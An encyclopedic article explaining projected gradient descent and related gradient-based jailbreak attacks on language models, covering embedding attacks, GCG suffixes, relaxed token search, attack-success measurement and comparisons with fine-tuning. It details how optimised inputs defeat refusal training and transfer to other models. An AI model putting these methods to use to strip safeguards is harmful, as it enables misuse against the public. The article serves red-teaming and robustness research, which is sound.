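# Projected gradient descent attacks on the safety training of language models

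## Background: safety fine-tuning, adversarial inputs and projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an optimisation method that repeatedly takes a step along a gradient and then moves the result to the nearest point in an allowed set. Machine learning security researchers adopted it in the late 2010s to search for inputs that make image classifiers fail. They now apply it and several related methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

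Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. An input that makes such a model comply anyway is called a jailbreak. People can write jailbreaks by hand, but gradient methods search for them automatically. This is a stricter test of the model's learned refusal, which often fails when an optimiser can search freely for an input. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes current models as typically refusing harmful requests under ordinary prompting but remaining vulnerable to optimised suffixes, altered tokens and paraphrases. Almost all the evidence from gradient methods concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights), because computing a gradient through a model requires its weights.

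### From text to probabilities

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) represents token number i as a one-hot vector, a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, equal to 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the model's embedding matrix by this vector picks out column i of the matrix, a vector of d real numbers called the token's embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers that mix information between positions. A last matrix turns the final position's vector into one score for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives the probability of each possible next token. Software picks a token using these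 probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model computes next-token probabilities from embeddings by arithmetic on real numbers, so it can do this for any sequence of d-dimensional vectors, including vectors that match no column of the embedding matrix and therefore correspond to no text. Meyer and colleagues call such sequences "soft" prompts, as distinct from "hard" prompts, which consist of tokens.

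The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Taking the negative logarithm gives the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the reply. If a model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the reply has probability 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. A gradient lists how fast this loss changes as each number in the computation changes slightly. Training holds the text fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the input, usually to make some chosen reply more likely.

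### What safety fine-tuning changes

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text continues a harmful request much as it would any other. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches it to refuse such requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method as a mixture of training the model to imitate example replies and optimising it on preferences between replies.

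Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one popular method of the second sort, shows what such training does and leaves undone. As Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, set it out, each training example holds a prompt x, a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻. Training lowers the average over these examples of

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

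Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss penalises departures from the reference. The loss falls when the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one. It is averaged only over prompts in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on any other input. The data can also be poor. Kumar and colleagues checked two widely used preference datasets and found that 82.2% of the preferred replies in one were unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected replies in the other were safe.

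Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock apologies or refusals 96.1% of the time. Its counterpart without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but this rate fell to as low as 2.1% when the researchers forced it to begin with a refusal. Along harmful replies, the two models' next-token probabilities differed greatly in the first few tokens and were similar further in. After enough harmful opening words, the safety-trained model continued harmfully more than half the time.

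That pattern was found in models from 2023 and 2024, and safety training doesn't always produce it. Kumar and colleagues extended the effect beyond the opening tokens by presenting preference pairs in order from easy to hard and updating the reference model between stages. This lowered the success rates of five jailbreak attacks by 16.5 percentage points, averaged over three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

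### Adversarial examples and PGD on images

The idea of using gradients to find a model's failures comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but changes a model's prediction. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently showed that gradients can construct them effectively, and one group demonstrated this on deep networks that classify images. The altered image can look unchanged to a human.

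The effect is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits, which it did with 99.2% accuracy. They then moved every pixel by a fixed amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the loss, and accuracy dropped to 6.4%. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. PGD takes many smaller steps instead:

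x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The step size is α. The function Π returns the point to the allowed set, which in their experiments contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, the perturbation radius. (The plus sign is there because the attacker wants the loss on the correct label to rise. An attack that wants a chosen reply to become likely subtracts the gradient.)

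If an image has two pixels with original values (0.50, 0.20), a radius of 0.10 lets the first pixel range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30, so the allowed set is a square. If the search has reached (0.56, 0.14) and the gradient there is (2.0, 0.3), both signs are positive, so a step of size 0.06 adds 0.06 to each pixel and leads to (0.62, 0.20). The first value is now outside its range, so projection moves the image to the nearest allowed point, (0.60, 0.20), and the next step starts there. For a square, projection means clipping each coordinate to its range. Other allowed sets need other projections, and much of the work of adapting PGD to language is choosing the set.

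PGD may not find the worst input, because the loss of a neural network has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the maxima it reached were far apart but had almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and called PGD a universal "first-order" adversary. Their evidence was empirical, and they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. The finding gave them a reason to train networks on the inputs PGD produces, a method now called adversarial training. Their digit classifier, trained this way, kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. A classifier for small colour photographs kept 45.8%, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images.

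PGD remains the standard benchmark attack for image models, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), and it applies almost unchanged to language models that accept images.

### Why text resists the method

Tokens are discrete, so PGD cannot change one slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. Any two distinct one-hot vectors differ by 1 in two coordinates, so if PGD searches within a radius of 0.10 around one of them, the only token in the allowed set is the original. Token embeddings have the same problem because they are a finite set of points in d-dimensional space. A small step from one embedding lands between tokens, and rounding to the nearest token usually undoes the step. Rounding only at the end lets the search move further, but the loss at a point between tokens can be very different from the loss at the nearest token, so an attack that seemed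 successful before rounding may fail once it is converted to text.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two earlier methods that applied ordinary gradient optimisation to a continuous stand-in for the text. Neither method made Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, output any of the exact harmful strings being targeted. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) got PGD to work on text by controlling the rounding error.

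The allowed set also means something different for images and text. With images, a small radius stands for a change that people would not notice. A jailbreak does not need to be inconspicuous. In the setting that Geisler and colleagues use, the attacker may fill a stretch of the prompt with any tokens, even nonsensical ones. The problem is hard because the input must consist of tokens. Embedding attacks drop that constraint and accept vectors that match no text. Continuous relaxation lets the search run over weighted mixtures of tokens but steers it back towards single tokens.

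Most papers compare these methods with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the discrete attack that Zou and colleagues introduced. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and optimises a string of tokens after it to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. It uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements. In each round, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if a different token stood in each position. GCG then draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the most promising ones, runs the model on each to find the true loss, and keeps the best. Every intermediate result is therefore real text, and no rounding is necessary. Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix against each of two models, using 25 harmful requests. On new requests to the same model, the Llama-2-7B-Chat suffix worked 84% of the time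 and the Vicuna-7B suffix 98%. Discrete attacks like this need a lot of computation, typically more than 100,000 model calls by Geisler and colleagues' estimate. GCG is an older attack, but developers of new safety training still test against it, as *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) did for models that reason before answering.

### Access and the measurement of success

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks cover the range in between. For language models, the weights matter most, so "white-box access" here means access to the weights and therefore to gradients. NIST concedes that this is a strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test systems against the worst case.

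The two settings are connected, because an input found on one model sometimes works on another. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes optimised on open models, with several tries per request, succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that transfer still occurs, though its success depends on the quality of the suffix and the robustness of the target. Embedding attacks can't be transferred this way through a chat window, which accepts text rather than vectors.

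Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a common version counts a request as a success if any one of several attempts passes. This version depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works one time in a hundred reaches about 60% after 90 attempts.

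The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, matters as much. The older kind, which requires less computation, searches the reply for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a success if it contains none of 30 such phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message. The other common kind is a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful compliance. Many recent studies instead give a general-purpose language model written grading instructions.

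Nguyen and colleagues used one judge of each kind to score GCG attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests and a shorter search than in the original paper. The figures in brackets are for the same requests with no attack.

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% (0%) | 90% (30%) | 74% (8%) |
| Trained classifier | 4% (0%) | 36% (4%) | 24% (0%) |
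| Language model with grading instructions | 18% (0%) | 34% (24%) | 28% (0%) |

GCG appears highly effective on Vicuna by the first measure, but by the last it adds ten percentage points to the model's score without an attack. Phrase matching overcounts because a reply can contain no refusal phrase and still not answer the request. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the language-model judge. Of 50 Vicuna replies to these attacks, 31 only translated the request back into English. When Llama 2 was asked each unaltered request 100 times, it counted as failing on all 50 requests by phrase matching and on half of them by the language-model judge.

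Human labels are needed to determine which judge is right when judges disagree. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human verdicts on 400 replies, some of them produced under GCG. HarmBench, a trained classifier, matched the human verdicts on 88.3% of replies. StrongReject, which checks for refusal and then grades how specific and convincing the answer is, matched them on 89.5%. JADES, which splits the request into sub-questions, did best at 92.3%, and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. JADES's developers also built the dataset, which might have favoured it, but JADES also did best on an independent set of 330 replies.

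## Attacking the embeddings of an open-weight model

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can feed the model any vectors, so the attacker does not have to find words that defeat its safety training. An embedding attack uses gradients to choose the vectors.

### The compliant opening

A gradient needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the input. The harmfulness of a reply does not, because a judge grades the finished text, which the software builds by picking one token after another. Most attacks therefore optimize something easier to compute. The attacker writes the first few words of a compliant reply, usually a phrase of agreement and a restatement of the request, and searches for an input that makes the model likely to start with them. GCG uses the same target. The search ignores the rest of the reply and relies on the model to continue as it began, which is reasonable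 if safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2.

As with any reply, the probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Here is an invented example with an opening of four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Whole opening | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.00043 | 7.75 |
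| After the attack | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The last two columns hold the same information, because the opening's probability is exp(−L), where L is the loss: exp(−7.75) is about 0.00043 and exp(−0.74) about 0.48. Lowering the loss and making the opening likely are one and the same task. (Some software averages the loss over the m tokens of the opening instead of adding it up. The probability is then exp(−m · L).)

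Before the attack, the first token contributes 6.91 of the 7.75. A model that has learned to start with an apology is very unlikely to start with a phrase of agreement, but once that phrase is in place, the words after it are fairly likely even without the attack. Most of the search therefore goes into one or two positions. The attack does not need to bring the probability of the whole opening close to 1. In the second row, every token has a probability above one half, so software that always picks the most likely token will produce the opening every time, even though random sampling would produce it only 48% of the time.

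The opening of the reply is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. A model can agree and then refuse, or agree and write something useless, so some newer attacks score whole replies.

### Gradient steps without a projection

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, gave the embedding attack on chat models its standard form. They leave the weights and the harmful request unchanged and place a few extra vectors after the request. Each step then updates these vectors by

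e_new = e − α · sign(∇ₑL)

where e holds all the numbers in the added vectors, α is the step size and L is the loss on the compliant opening. Every number in every added vector moves at every step, whereas GCG changes one token at a time. In Llama-2-7B an embedding has 4,096 numbers, so 20 added vectors give the search about 82,000 numbers to adjust. The researchers also tried plain gradient descent and several other variants, and found the signed version the most stable.

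This is the PGD update without the projection Π. Schwinn and colleagues set no perturbation radius because they wanted to know the worst the model could do. The added vectors also have no original text to resemble.

Even without a projection, the step size α and the number of steps T limit how far the search can go. A signed step moves each number by at most α, so after T steps no number is more than T · α from where it started. PGD with a radius of T · α or larger would follow the same path, because the projection would never change anything.

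Embedding changes do not have to be large to alter a model's behaviour. *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, a defence from April 2026, adjusts the prompt's embeddings to make a safe reply more likely. It reports that in every case the adjusted vectors still had the original tokens as their nearest neighbours, so the text of the prompt stayed the same even though the reply changed.

### One request or many

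An individual attack fits its vectors to a single request. For request xᵢ with compliant opening yᵢ, it looks for the e that minimises L(xᵢ, e, yᵢ), and it has to start again for the next request. A universal attack fits one set of vectors to N requests together by minimising the average loss:

(1/N) · [ L(x₁, e, y₁) + … + L(x_N, e, y_N) ]

If three requests give gradients of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 for some number in e, the mean is 0.2 and the signed step lowers that number by α. This helps with two of the requests and slightly hurts the third. Changes that suit only one request tend to cancel out, leaving those that make the model more compliant in general. The attacker can then put the same vectors after a request that was not used in the search.

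Whether an attack is individual or universal affects what its success shows. An individual attack can adjust tens of thousands of numbers to reach a single target, so it might force a particular string out of the model, which would reveal little about the model's safety training. A universal attack uses one set of vectors, which cannot hold the answers to hundreds of unseen requests. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used only universal attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* because they wanted to attribute any success to abilities the model already had.

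### The experiments of 2024

The two versions of *Soft Prompt Threats* give different numbers. For the preprint of February 2024, Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models with 520 harmful requests. Individual attacks had a cumulative success rate of at least 99.4% in each model's best setting. They needed 9 steps on average to obtain the compliant opening, and the researchers described them as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on text.

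"Cumulative" makes the first of these figures generous. The search ran for 200 steps, and the researchers had the model write a reply at every tenth step. A request counted as a success if any of these 20 replies passed the judge. The effect of so many chances is visible in the results for Llama 2, where the preprint also gives the success rate at the moment the compliant opening first appeared:

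| Added vectors | Success at the first compliant opening | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 100% |

So with 20 vectors, nearly a third of the replies that opened with agreement did not count as harmful at first.

Llama 2 is also the most informative of the four models. The Mistral model in the preprint had only been through pretraining, so it had no refusal training to defeat. Llama Guard classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Even without any attack, Vicuna complied with a fair number of harmful requests in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

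The preprint's judge searched for refusal phrases, so it may have counted some refusals as successful attacks and some successful attacks as refusals. Attacks on Mistral consistently failed on a dozen requests, all of which contain the word "illegal" or "legally". A model with no safety training has no obvious reason to refuse exactly these requests, so the judge probably classified the replies as refusals because of their wording.

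For the final version, published in December 2024, Schwinn and colleagues switched to the HarmBench requests and the trained HarmBench classifier. Individual attacks reached 100% cumulative success on every model, including a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Using the classifier resolves the objection about phrase matching, but the attack still had 20 chances to succeed on each request.

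The appendix describes the graded text as 100 tokens generated after the request, the added vectors and the target opening. The plainest reading is that the compliant opening was already in the input when the model began to write. If so, some of the measured success of both versions could come from that opening rather than from the vectors.

To assess the quality of the replies, Schwinn and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well. Perplexity was lower under attack than without, which suggests the replies were fluent, although repetitive text also scores low. A classifier for toxic language rated the attacked replies of Llama 2 and Mistral as significantly more toxic than the ordinary ones, but the difference for Vicuna was not significant. For a universal attack on Llama 2, replies obtained at a lower loss were more often toxic, which is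 some evidence that the compliant opening is a useful target. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, which they list as a limitation.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Someone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, and a short run on examples of compliance removes much of its tendency to refuse. As a baseline, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 examples from a set of red-teaming dialogues, in which people had tried to get harmful replies out of a model. Separately, they fitted a universal embedding attack to 130 of the 520 requests. On the remaining 390, the fine-tuned model complied 88.8% of the time. The embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. It also needed less memory, and no examples of harmful replies beyond the compliant openings.

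The margin of about five points depends on when the universal attacks were stopped. They did worse when they ran for longer, probably because the vectors became too closely fitted to the requests used in the search. At the end of the full runs on the same split of requests, success on Llama 2 was between 66.9% and 89.7%, depending on the number of vectors. An attacker could watch the replies and stop at a good moment, so 93.6% is a fair measure of what the attack can do. But fine-tuning was run for only one fixed length, on one small dataset, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is stronger.

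The final version of the paper reports 91.6% for the embedding attack after 20 steps and 88.8% for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is the same in both versions even though the test requests and the judge had changed, so the researchers may not have remeasured it.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking. The researchers ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongReject. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples brought the average score to 0.82, and a variant that pairs the harmful examples with jailbreak prompts brought it to 0.84. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little. This time the comparison favored fine-tuning, because for each model the researchers tried 40 configurations of every fine-tuning attack and kept the most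 harmful one that preserved the model's general abilities. They ran the embedding attack in only one configuration, taken from earlier work, because searching for a better one would have required too much computation.

Hossain and colleagues estimate that one run of the embedding attack took seven to eight times as much computation as one fine-tuning run, while Schwinn and colleagues found that the embedding attack took less. Both can be right, because Schwinn and colleagues' 2024 comparison used a universal attack, which an attacker optimises only once. Individual attacks need more computation for every new request, whereas a fine-tuned model answers all later requests without any further optimisation. Fine-tuning therefore takes less computation for a long list of requests, but few methods are faster than the embedding attack for a handful. In the final version of *Soft Prompt Threats*,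 the embedding attack took little more than a second per request on average, and the text attacks took between three and a half and 37 minutes.

### Newer open models

Embedding attacks still work on the open models of 2025 and 2026. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, report high success on all four open chat models they tested. Gradients may not be necessary. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) finds that six open-weight models gave harmful replies under embedding changes made without gradients.

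How often the attacks succeed depends heavily on who is judging. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, a paper about a defence, first measured two models without that defence. They scored the same replies with five judges, the last of which had instructions to count only concrete, usable help. The table also has the results of a text attack, in which a second language model learned by trial and error to rewrite the requests:

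| Judge | Llama 3 8B, embedding attack | Llama 3 8B, text attack | Qwen3 8B, embedding attack | Qwen3 8B, text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 78% | 83.9% | 68% | 72.2% |
| StrongReject | 43% | 76.8% | 44% | 64.3% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 98.5% | 57% | 95.6% |
| JailJudge | 76% | 90.8% | 54% | 81.4% |
| Usable help only | 36% | 66.3% | 57% | 60.0% |

The embedding attack on Llama 3 succeeded either almost always or about a third of the time, depending on the judge. The difference between a rate near 100% from 2024 and a rate of 36% from 2026 is therefore not evidence that newer models resist the attack better.

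The text attack did better than the embedding attack by every judge on both models, although Simko and colleagues describe embedding attacks as worst-case stress tests. In principle, the best embedding input is at least as harmful as the best text input of the same length, because every text is also a sequence of embeddings. The two attacks were tested on different numbers of requests, 123 and 205, so small gaps mean little, but several of the gaps are large. The most likely explanation is that the embedding attack searched a larger space but had a less useful objective. It only made a fixed opening likely, while the text attack was rewarded according to a judge's assessment of the reply and could also supply the reply's first words.

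### How much the attack adds to the threat

The open-weight threat model assumes an attacker who has a copy of the weights and runs the model privately. The developer can't filter the attacker's messages, close their account or update their copy. Hossain and colleagues point out that a developer also can't enforce any safeguard that acts during or after someone else's fine-tuning. Any protection must therefore be in the weights at release. The same reasoning applies to a closed model if its weights leak, but not to one behind an ordinary chat service, where users can send only text.

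Schwinn and colleagues argue that embedding attacks on open models deserve attention because these models are catching up with closed ones and the attacks need so little compute. They also suggest using such attacks to examine models, including those that have supposedly unlearned a subject, and think the attacks might help in attacking closed systems. Rounding the optimised vectors to the nearest tokens did not produce a working text attack, but a Llama 2 model under embedding attack would write jailbreak prompts, which it otherwise refused to do. With 200 attempts per request, these prompts succeeded for 43.6% of requests.

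Embedding attacks add little to what an attacker can already do. Anyone able to run one has the weights and can fine-tune the model, and TamperBench found at least one highly effective way to tamper with each of its 21 models. Even fine-tuning on harmless text made the models more harmful. The attacker may not need to fine-tune at all, because other people have already published versions of popular open models with the refusals removed. Simko and colleagues used one to write training data for their defence. Writing the beginning of the model's reply is also easier than an embedding attack and requires no optimisation. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) finds that recent large open-weight models mostly comply when someone does this. An embedding attack has to search for an input that makes the model produce that beginning, while a person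 who controls the software can write it in directly.

The attack's remaining advantage is that it leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues chose the configuration that made Qwen3-8B most harmful, without regard for its other abilities, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. After an embedding attack, removing the added vectors restores the original model. This is a modest advantage, because careful fine-tuning also avoids most of the damage.

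The case for embedding attacks is stronger when they are used to test a model. Che and colleagues compare this to engineers testing a structure under heavier loads than it will bear in use. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a search through text gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. If an attack with more freedom predicts which models will fail against new text attacks, it is worth running even on a model that the public will only reach through a chat window.

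Che and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Versions that were vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks. The correlations weakened when the UK AI Security Institute added text attacks that the other researchers had not seen. Che and colleagues single out the correlations for fine-tuning on harmless text and for pruning, which deletes some of the weights, as holding up. Fine-tuning on relevant material was the more cautious test. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best known text attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as the institute's attacks on 60.

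The evidence is weaker for refusal training. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. The success rates of attacks that tampered with the model, including embedding attacks, correlated well with that of a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. They found no clear correlation with the five single-turn text attacks, and attributed this to having only nine models.

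## Searching for a text prompt by relaxing and projecting tokens

In 2024, Geisler and colleagues introduced a version of PGD that produces a prompt someone can type. It uses a continuous relaxation, searching over weighted mixtures of tokens. After every step, it converts the mixtures into a real prompt and tests it.

### Mixtures of tokens

The attack keeps the harmful request fixed and searches for a suffix to put after it. For each position in the suffix, it stores one weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights for a position must be nonnegative and sum to one, and the set of all such lists of weights is the probability simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens, the simplex is a triangle. Its corners, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are the one-hot vectors of the three tokens, and all its other points are mixtures of them.

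Multiplying the embedding matrix by (0.8, 0.2, 0) gives 0.8 times the first token's embedding plus 0.2 times the second's, and the model can process the result like any other vector. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a suffix of 20 positions has 640,000 weights, far more than the roughly 82,000 numbers in an embedding attack of the same length. The relaxed search still has less freedom, because an average of token embeddings always lies between them, whereas an embedding attack can move a vector anywhere.

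The loss is the same as in the embedding attack: the cross-entropy of a compliant opening.

### One step on a three-token vocabulary

Suppose the weights for one position are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the gradient of the loss is (−0.6, −0.4, 0.6). Raising either of the first two weights would lower the loss, and raising the third would increase it. With a step size of 0.5, the search subtracts half the gradient and arrives at (0.9, 0.5, −0.2). These numbers sum to 1.2 and one is negative, so they no longer describe a mixture.

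The first projection moves them to the nearest point of the simplex, measured in a straight line. That point has the form

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0)

where sᵢ is a weight after the gradient step and ψ is the one number that makes the results sum to one. Every weight that stays positive changes by the same amount, because spreading a change evenly is the shortest way to alter a total. In the example the three weights cannot all stay positive: each would lose about 0.07, and the third would still be below zero. So the third becomes 0. The first two sum to 1.4 and have to sum to 1, so each loses 0.2, and the result is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

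Setting the negative weight to zero and dividing the others by their total would give a valid mixture, (0.64, 0.36, 0), but one slightly farther from the original weights. Unlike division, subtraction also sets small positive weights to exactly zero. This has a large effect with a real vocabulary. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model, the number of tokens with any weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position.

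The second projection limits how evenly a mixture may be spread. Geisler and colleagues measure the spread by the Gini entropy:

S = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

A single token has an entropy of 0, and k tokens with equal weights have an entropy of 1 − 1/k. For (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. Suppose the limit is 0.32. The mixture is too spread out, so the projection pushes it directly away from the most even mixture of the tokens that still have weight, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0). All mixtures of k tokens with entropy S lie at the same distance from that centre:

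R = √(1 − S − 1/k)

For two tokens and an entropy of 0.32, R is √0.18, or about 0.424. The mixture (0.7, 0.3, 0) differs from the centre by (0.2, −0.2, 0), a distance of about 0.283. Multiplying this difference by 1.5 gives (0.3, −0.3, 0), which has length R. Adding that to the centre gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), whose entropy is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32.

With more than two tokens, the stretch can push a weight below zero, and the search must then apply the first projection again. Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the same limit gives roughly (0.75, 0.25, 0), which has an entropy of 0.38. A single step therefore doesn't enforce the limit exactly, but repeated steps bring the entropy down to it.

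Finally, the search takes the token with the largest weight in each position. It runs the model on this real prompt, computes the loss and keeps the prompt if it is the best so far. The next gradient step starts from the mixture (0.8, 0.2, 0) rather than the token (1, 0, 0), so the second token's weight can still grow larger than the first's. If many steps pass without a better prompt, the search restarts from the best one so far.

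Geisler and colleagues also relax the length of the suffix. They give each position a number m between 0 and 1 that scales how strongly later positions attend to it. They add log m to the attention scores, which the model exponentiates, so an m of 1 changes nothing and an m of 0 removes the token. The search can then gradually add or remove tokens by following the gradient with respect to m.

### Why rounding can destroy a solution

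A vector halfway between two token embeddings can affect the model in a way that neither token does alone. A gradient-based search will use such vectors if they lower the loss, and rounding them to actual tokens then removes the effect that made the input work.

Rounding also treats each position separately. Suppose either "New York" or "Los Angeles" would work as two consecutive tokens in a prompt. The search might give "New" a weight of 0.51 and "Los" 0.49 in the first position, and "York" 0.49 and "Angeles" 0.51 in the second. Taking the largest weight in each position produces "New Angeles".

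A low entropy limit reduces both problems. The loss changes continuously with the weights, so a mixture of (0.99, 0.01, 0) has almost the same loss as the first token. But a low limit also restricts movement, and a limit of zero leaves only the corners of the simplex. Geisler and colleagues therefore vary the limit during a run so that the search can move more freely early on and still end with concentrated mixtures.

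Two older methods handle the problem differently. The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), optimises a probability distribution over tokens and feeds the model random samples from it. As *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, the samples come from the Gumbel-softmax formula:

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + gₖ)/T)

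where θⱼ is the score of token j, gⱼ is random noise and T is a temperature. At a low temperature each sample is almost a single token, so the model sees something close to real text. The distribution behind the samples can stay undecided, though. If two tokens have equal scores, half the samples are close to one and half are close to the other. Geisler and colleagues point out that nothing in the formula pushes the scores towards a decision. PEZ, a method from 2023, rounds to real tokens before every run of the model. This removes the gap between the relaxed and the real loss, but PEZ then uses a gradient measured at the rounded tokens to move vectors that are somewhere else. These are the two gradient methods that failed in Zou and colleagues' tests of 2023.

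Even a sequence of real tokens may change when it is typed as text. An attack works with token numbers, but a chat service receives text and splits it into tokens again. If the search picks "un" and "happy" for neighbouring positions, a tokenizer whose vocabulary includes "unhappy" may turn them into one token, so the model receives a different input. The same can happen where the suffix meets the request. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing attacks, checks for this by converting the whole conversation to text and tokenizing it again. This check rejected 56.4% of 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 runs of GCG, while an older check of the suffix alone rejected 54.7%. The difference is small on average, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older check would have changed when typed. PGD picks the token with the largest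 weight regardless of its neighbours, so its prompts need the same check.

### The experiment of 2024

Geisler and colleagues tested PGD on 100 harmful requests and three models of 7 billion parameters from 2023: Vicuna and two versions of Falcon. For Vicuna they report success rates, which they judged by searching the replies for refusal phrases:

| Method | Success within 60 seconds | Steps per second |
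|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD takes more steps per second than GCG because it tests one rounded prompt after computing each gradient, while GCG tests hundreds of candidates. Geisler and colleagues conclude that PGD is as effective as GCG and up to ten times faster.

The 60 seconds are an average. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, and the researchers divided the total time by 25, so each batch took 25 minutes. This is a fair way to measure the time needed to test a model on many requests, which was their aim, but a single request would take longer than 60 seconds. The researchers also tuned PGD and GBDA on Vicuna with 50 of the requests, which probably helped both methods on this model.

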